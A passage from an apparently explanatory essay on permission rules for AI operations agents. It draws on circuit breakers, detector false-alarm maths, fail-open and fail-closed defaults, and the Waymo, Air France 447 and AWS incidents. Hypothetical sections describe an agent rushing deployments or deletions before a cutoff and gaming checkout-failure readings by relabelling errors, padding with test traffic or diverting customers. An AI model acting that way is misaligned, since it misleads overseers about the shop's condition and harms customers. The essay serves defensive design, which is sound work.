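3. As the price approaches the limit, the optimists therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing.
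4. Their selling pushes the price down towards the limit. At the limit itself, the price reflects only what the pessimists think the shares are worth.

The circuit breaker therefore makes the price more likely to reach the limit. Traders call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had already argued that halts can make prices less stable by causing traders to act early.

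Based on the model, Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a circuit breaker existed can severely underestimate how often it will trigger. The shop would have the same problem if it set its 5% limit from past failure rates, because permissions did not depend on those rates at the time.

#### Evidence for and against

The paper's final version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the model on trades in US share-index futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market got closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, all as the model predicts. But a market close to a halt is usually responding to bad news, which could produce some of the same effects without a circuit breaker.

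The US circuit breaker, which first triggers at a 7% fall, halted trading four times in March 2020. Nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' own trade body, found that just before those halts traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped stabilize the market overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. It also cited the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days prices then stayed near the 7% level for most of the session.

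The magnet effect may depend on how tight the threshold is. Vereckey reports Chen's view that a threshold can backfire if it is too tight for the market's normal volatility. In Chen's view, China needed a wider one because its market is more volatile than the US market. That would fit both the trouble in China and the mixed American results, though two bad days in China are little evidence.

#### A release in a hurry

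Suppose 4% of checkouts are failing, the rate is rising, and the operations agent has instructions to release a new feature today. If it waits, it may lose permission to deploy. Deploying immediately is the plan most likely to complete the task, but also the most likely to harm the checkout. Engineers have the same incentive to deploy early before a change freeze, and they know exactly when their permission will end.

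Research on investors doesn't establish that an AI agent would hurry in this way, but the shop can easily remove most of the incentive. A share sale is final as soon as it happens, whereas a rollout to 30 servers takes half an hour and the shop rechecks the failure rate every minute. If the agent starts a rollout at 4.9% and the rate reaches 5% three minutes later, the system stops the rollout after about three servers, so the agent gains very little by hurrying.

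Deletions are more like share sales, because an agent can rush them through before a cutoff. At five a second, it could delete 300 products in the last minute before it lost permission. The shop could avoid a single cutoff by gradually lowering the permitted number of deletions per minute as failures rise.

### Better readings without a better checkout

An agent can also engage in metric gaming, which means improving a reading while leaving the checkout as it was or making it worse. Suppose 90 of 1,500 checkout attempts fail in an hour, a rate of 6%, and the agent has lost permission to deploy. The table shows what the next hour might look like after four different changes.

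| Change | Failures counted | Attempts counted | Measured rate | Customers unable to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,500 | 6.0% | 90 |
| Relabel 70 timeouts as "customer gave up" | 20 | 1,500 | 1.3% | 90 |
| Add 3,500 automated test checkouts, which all succeed | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 90 |
| Send 300 customers, including 80 whose payments would fail, to a "try again later" page | 10 | 1,200 | 0.8% | 310 |
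| Roll back the faulty release | 5 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 5 |

All four changes bring the rate below 2%, so the agent can deploy again after ten minutes, but only the rollback helps customers. Diverting customers more than triples the number who can't pay.

Silencing an alert would not change the failure rate, but staff might then miss the problem and not declare an incident. It would also lower the severity score in a system such as STRATUS, which counts alerts.

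Each of these changes can have an innocent reason. Some timeouts do happen because customers gave up, automated tests are good practice, and engineers often divert traffic from a faulty component. But if the agent tries several reasonable changes and stops as soon as it can deploy again, it will stop after whichever one improved the reading, whether or not that change fixed anything. If the agent keeps notes on what worked, it may start with the same change next time, and the developers waiting for a release have little reason to object.

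### The rule for signals an agent can influence

A permission rule should therefore use a signal that the agent can change only by changing the condition it measures. The error rate doesn't meet this requirement if the agent can lower it by relabelling errors instead of rolling back the faulty release so that the checkout works again.

To apply the rule, staff can check whether each action the agent's permission ceiling allows could change the reading without changing customers' experience. Suppose the checkout servers counted their own failures.

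| Action | How it could change the reading | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | It normally couldn't | None needed |
| Restart a server | It could reset the server's failure count to zero | Count failures at the gateway |
| Roll back a release | The older version might report fewer kinds of error | Count failures at the gateway |
| Deploy a release | New code could report a failure as a success | Compare with the card company's payments |
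| Delete data | It could remove records of failures | Keep those records where the agent can't delete them |

Keeping the counting program out of the agent's reach protects against forged readings, but it is not enough here. A new release could send customers an apology page with a success code, and the gateway would count a successful checkout. The shop can't prevent this if the agent writes or deploys the checkout's code, but it can check the count against payments the agent doesn't control. Urbina and colleagues found support for such comparisons in data from a working water facility, where detectors that used two closely related signals left less room for an undetected attack than detectors that used one, provided the attacker controlled only one of the signals.

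The rule is harder to satisfy when the agent's ordinary work changes the condition. At 86% load, the agent could bring the load down to about 69% by turning away a fifth of customers. The reading would be accurate and the agent would have followed the rule, but the shop wanted a low load so that it could serve its customers. The shop would need a second condition, such as a minimum share of customers who can still reach the checkout.

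The refunds agent has a similar problem if its limit depends on how many customers dispute charges with their card company. Customers who get a refund rarely dispute the charge, so an agent that approves every request will keep disputes low and its own limit high. The shop would do better to have a person check a random sample of the agent's refunds.

Sometimes no independent signal exists. If a shop's agent sorts customer complaints and its permissions depend on how many are serious, the agent's own labels are the measurement. An agent that gains from a low count has no reason to inflate it, so a high count is still believable, and the shop can withdraw permissions automatically in response. A low count is weaker evidence, so a person should confirm it before the agent gets those permissions back.

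## False alarms, missing data and safe defaults

The shop's detectors will sometimes be wrong even when nobody is attacking them or gaming a metric. Each false alarm causes an unnecessary contraction, in which the agent loses permissions it could have used safely. The share of contractions that are unnecessary depends heavily on how rare incidents are.

### How many contractions are warranted

Suppose one minute in 1,000 falls within a real incident, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of incident minutes and 1% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 minutes, about ten weeks, there would be 100 incident minutes and 99,900 ordinary ones. The detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

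In general, the share of warranted alarms, which researchers call precision, is

precision = π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of minutes that belong to incidents, *h* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate in ordinary minutes.

The agent loses more than 1% of its ordinary working time because the shop uses hysteresis, restoring a permission only after ten quiet minutes. If false alarms come at random in 1% of ordinary minutes, the restriction applies for 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of ordinary time.

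Published tests of detectors can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. It scored 0.879 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. That percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. The shop should expect similar swings, since the first hour of a big sale looks more like an incident than a quiet night does.

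A rule can be useful even if its detector has low precision. The shop's detector raises about 10.5 false alarms for each correct one. If the agent tries to deploy equally often during false and correct alarms, blocking deployments is worthwhile when a deployment during an incident does more than 10.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. That is plausible for deployments and very likely for deletions. But blocking a rollback during an incident usually does harm, and a more precise detector would not change that.

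A milder response also makes false alarms less disruptive. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) built a system with five responses, from allowing an action to isolating the agent. When they replaced these with only allow and deny, the share of legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted against rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because it had to either allow or deny every borderline case. The shop could require approval for deployments after a single alarm and forbid them only on stronger evidence.

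### Requiring several signals to agree

A second detector could provide stronger evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both raise an alarm in 0.95², or about 90%, of incident minutes and in 0.01², or 0.01%, of ordinary ones. If the shop contracts permissions only when both raise an alarm, it makes about 90 correct contractions and 10 false ones over the same ten weeks, so about 90% are warranted. But it now misses almost 10% of incident minutes instead of 5%.

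Missing one minute of an incident matters little if the detectors catch the next. But some faults don't affect what a particular detector measures. If the checkout starts charging customers twice, the failure rate stays normal, so a rule that requires the failure-rate detector to trigger too will miss the whole incident.

More generally, the shop can withdraw a permission when at least *k* of *n* signals raise an alarm. If each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance of a contraction is

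*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signals from *n*. Setting *p* to 0.95 gives the chance in an incident minute, and 0.01 gives the chance in an ordinary one.

| Signals that must agree | Incident minutes missed | Contractions warranted | Signals to forge to force a contraction | Signals to suppress to prevent one |
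|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 9.8% | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 3% | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 99.9% | 3 | 1 |

Two of three is a good compromise here, since it misses fewer incident minutes than a single detector and raises far fewer false alarms.

The last two columns show how many signals an attacker must control. A permission-denial attack requires forging *k* alarms. Hiding a real incident, in which all *n* signals would raise an alarm, requires suppressing *n* − *k* + 1 of them so that fewer than *k* remain. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes permission denial harder but hiding an incident easier. Adding signals helps against both attacks, because a rule of three in five requires an attacker to control three signals either way.

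The shop can choose a different *k* for each action. One alarm out of three should be enough to stop deletions, which can wait, while stopping refunds might require two. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) instead proposes that an agent may act only if every applicable check passes, and it counts a missing result as a failure. This is the same as setting *k* to 1 for every action. Good results on some checks then can't offset a bad result on another, but this setting also produces the most false alarms.

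### When signals share a pipeline

A second detector's benefit depends on its errors being independent of the first's. If both detectors share a data collector whose faults cause half of each one's false alarms, each still has a 1% false-alarm rate, but they raise false alarms together in about 0.5% of ordinary minutes instead of 0.01%. The share of permission contractions that are warranted then falls from 90% to 15%. Even if the collector causes only a tenth of each detector's false alarms, the share is 46%.

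Pathak and Jain calculated that their system would wrongly isolate an agent at most 3.08% of the time if errors were independent. About 16% of their 10,000 simulations exceeded that limit, and they traced the excess to errors that occurred together.

The shop can check its own records for signs of shared causes. Two independent detectors should raise simultaneous false alarms about 10 times in ten weeks. If the shop finds 500 such cases, the detectors probably share a collector, a network or a piece of software.

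### What to allow when readings are missing

A signal can also stop reporting. If one of three signals is missing and the rule requires two alarms, the shop has to decide how to count the missing signal. If it counts as an alarm, either remaining signal can cause a contraction, and about 5% of contractions are warranted. If it counts as quiet, both remaining signals have to alarm, and the rule misses almost 10% of incident minutes.

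If all the signals are missing, or the decision point is down, the shop needs a default. One option is to fail closed, which means denying every request. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, denies actions if the component that decides on them crashes or takes too long. Failing closed is the safer default for actions that nobody can undo. It also prevents an attacker who can't forge a reading from gaining permissions by cutting it off.

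A checking system that fails open allows requests when it can't check them, so that a fault doesn't stop everything that depends on it. On 12 June 2025, Google added a policy with blank fields to Service Control, which checks requests to its cloud services against policies and quotas. The policy spread worldwide within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). A copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a software company, says Google will redesign Service Control to fail open.

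Failing open is less dangerous for a check on the shop's condition than for a check on identity, because the permission ceiling still applies.

Pathak and Jain measured both defaults. With forged telemetry, failing open let 18.4% of attacks through, while failing closed let 1.3% through but reduced availability by 8.2%. When attackers omitted telemetry, 7.7% of attacks got through under either default, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%. The system probably never detected the omissions in those 7.7%, so neither default applied.

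Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, prefers to "fail stale". If a new configuration is unreadable, its systems keep using the last one that worked. If there isn't one, they fail open or closed, as its engineers chose for that case. Failing stale suits the shop's policy, which stays valid until somebody changes it, but not its readings. If the fault that breaks the checkout also stops the collector, the last reading will still show 0.3% of checkouts failing.

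*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes replacing a missing reading with a forecast that has a wider margin of error if the reading changes slowly, or with a cautious assumption if it matters for safety. If there is no safe substitute, the system stops making optimizing changes. The shop could forecast its load at 3 a.m. fairly well, but not its failure rate.

### A small set of permissions that always works

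When an organization has no readings, it can fall back on a small fixed set of permissions instead of allowing or denying everything. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* takes this approach for data centres. Its design blocks any action that would increase power use, move work between machines or change network routes when the simulation that normally tests changes is unavailable. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) do the same for robots controlled by language models. Their system denies ordinary actions it can't check, but still lets a robot stop, move to a safe position or ask for help.

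The shop's earlier policy restricted the operations agent to reading telemetry once the readings were more than 60 seconds old. If the collector crashed, the agent would not be allowed to restart it, so no new readings would arrive and the restriction would never end. A better set of defaults might look like this.

| Action | Default without readings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Allow | It is harmless in every state |
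| Restart the telemetry collector | Allow, three times an hour | It may be the only way to get readings back |
| Roll back | Allow to a listed safe version, for releases from the past hour | A recent release is a likely cause, and staff can deploy it again |
| Issue refunds | Allow up to $50 | Any loss is small, and customers are waiting |
| Deploy | Deny unless an engineer approves | A delay usually costs less than a second fault |
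| Delete data | Deny | The loss may be permanent |

The agent should be able to restart the collector but not change its code or settings.

People can get locked out in the same way. Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own security products, so an outage that disabled those products could also have locked its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. During Google's outage, some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google's cloud. The shop should therefore keep at least one source of readings outside the systems it monitors.

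Staff also need to know when the defaults are in force. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has the system record any reduced mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. It also lets the fallback depend on the type of system, so a customer-support assistant might give a limited answer while a safety-critical controller might halt.

### Operational design domains

Halting is not always safe, as engineers of automated vehicles know. They specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, for example on certain streets, at speeds up to 70 km/h and in any weather except snow. If the vehicle leaves those conditions or develops a fault, and nobody takes over, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is unlikely. This usually means stopping, preferably at the side of the road.

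This is a developed form of state-conditioned permission.

| Automated driving | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the agent may deploy |
| Sensors and maps that show whether the car is still inside it | Telemetry and the decision point |
| Minimal risk condition | All 30 checkout servers running the last version that worked |
| Driving needed to get there | Permission to roll back |

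The shop's original rule specified only which permissions the agent would lose. An automated car that runs into snow at 70 km/h can't just lose permission to drive, because it has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a safe place. Likewise, stopping the checkout rollout left the shop running two versions at once. A rule modelled on automated driving would specify a safe end state and leave the agent the permissions it needs to reach it.

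Engineers also define the domain in advance, based on the conditions they have tested. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is Shajari's system, which reduces a trading agent's permissions when market conditions fall outside those assumed in its evaluation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation surged in the evening and created a backlog, so some cars waited in the road for an answer. A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

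The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though the number of cars may have been lower, since one car can stop several times. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

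Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car at a dark junction, but it becomes unsafe when hundreds of cars do it on the same evening and block the streets. Some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

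Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This will give the cars more freedom during an outage and reduce the demand on remote staff. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far staffing was at fault, because the company declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

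### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It had three airspeed systems with separate probes, and its flight-control computers combined them much like a two-of-three rule. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, describes the procedure:

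1. The computers normally used the middle of the three speeds.
2. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they discarded it and averaged the others.
3. If those two then disagreed too much, the computers rejected them as well and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

The autopilot also needed at least two valid sources. This arrangement works well if one probe fails, but ice crystals probably blocked all three at about the same time. The speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. Withdrawing its permissions was warranted because the readings were wrong. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds.

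The crew were not ready to take over. The captain was resting, and neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They received no clear message that the speeds disagreed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying range. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the readings went wrong, killing everyone on board.

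The aircraft's stall warning also handled missing data badly. If the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings the warning relied on as invalid, and the warning stopped, even though such a low speed is a sign of danger.

The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the weakness was not limited to one crew. The safety plan assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. On flight 447, the pilots lost control at the start, which also made it impossible to understand the problem.

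### When permissions shrink everywhere at once

A fallback that works for an isolated fault can fail when every copy of a system uses it at once. In both the Waymo and Air France cases, designers had relied on people to take over, and a single cause removed automatic control in many places or from several systems at once. Waymo had too few people to respond to its cars, and the Air France copilots were present but unprepared.

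This can happen without human involvement. In 2021, Facebook's address servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, were set to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the company's data centres. If only one location had a bad connection, this would have diverted traffic away from it. But the company's whole internal network went down, so all the address servers withdrew and became unreachable.

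AWS had a similar problem during its October 2025 outage, in a later phase that it dates from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. Health checks on its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, kept alternating between pass and fail. heise online's *AWS Outage* explains that automation removed working equipment and then put it back, and that the extra work slowed the checks further. Staff switched off the automatic checks nearly three hours after monitoring detected the problem. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, according to InfoQ (2025).

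The shop could set a similar limit for the permissions it needs in a crisis. If a rule is about to stop more than a third of the shop's agents from restarting servers or rolling back releases, the system could alert an engineer and leave those permissions in place until the engineer decides. Deletions don't need such a limit, because stopping all deletions for an hour does little harm.

If a contraction sends more decisions to people, there must be enough people to review them. An engineer who spends two minutes on each approval can handle 30 an hour. If a contraction raises requests from 20 an hour to 90, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After two hours, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about four hours. The shop should estimate how many requests a contraction would create if it affected every agent, and let urgent rollbacks skip the queue.

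The engineer also has to be able to do the work. The alert should include the reading that caused the contraction, what the agent was doing and which version each server is running. Engineers who have left deployments to an agent for a year may be as out of practice as the copilots were at flying by hand, so they need regular drills. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the agent should bring the checkout to its minimal risk condition and stop there.
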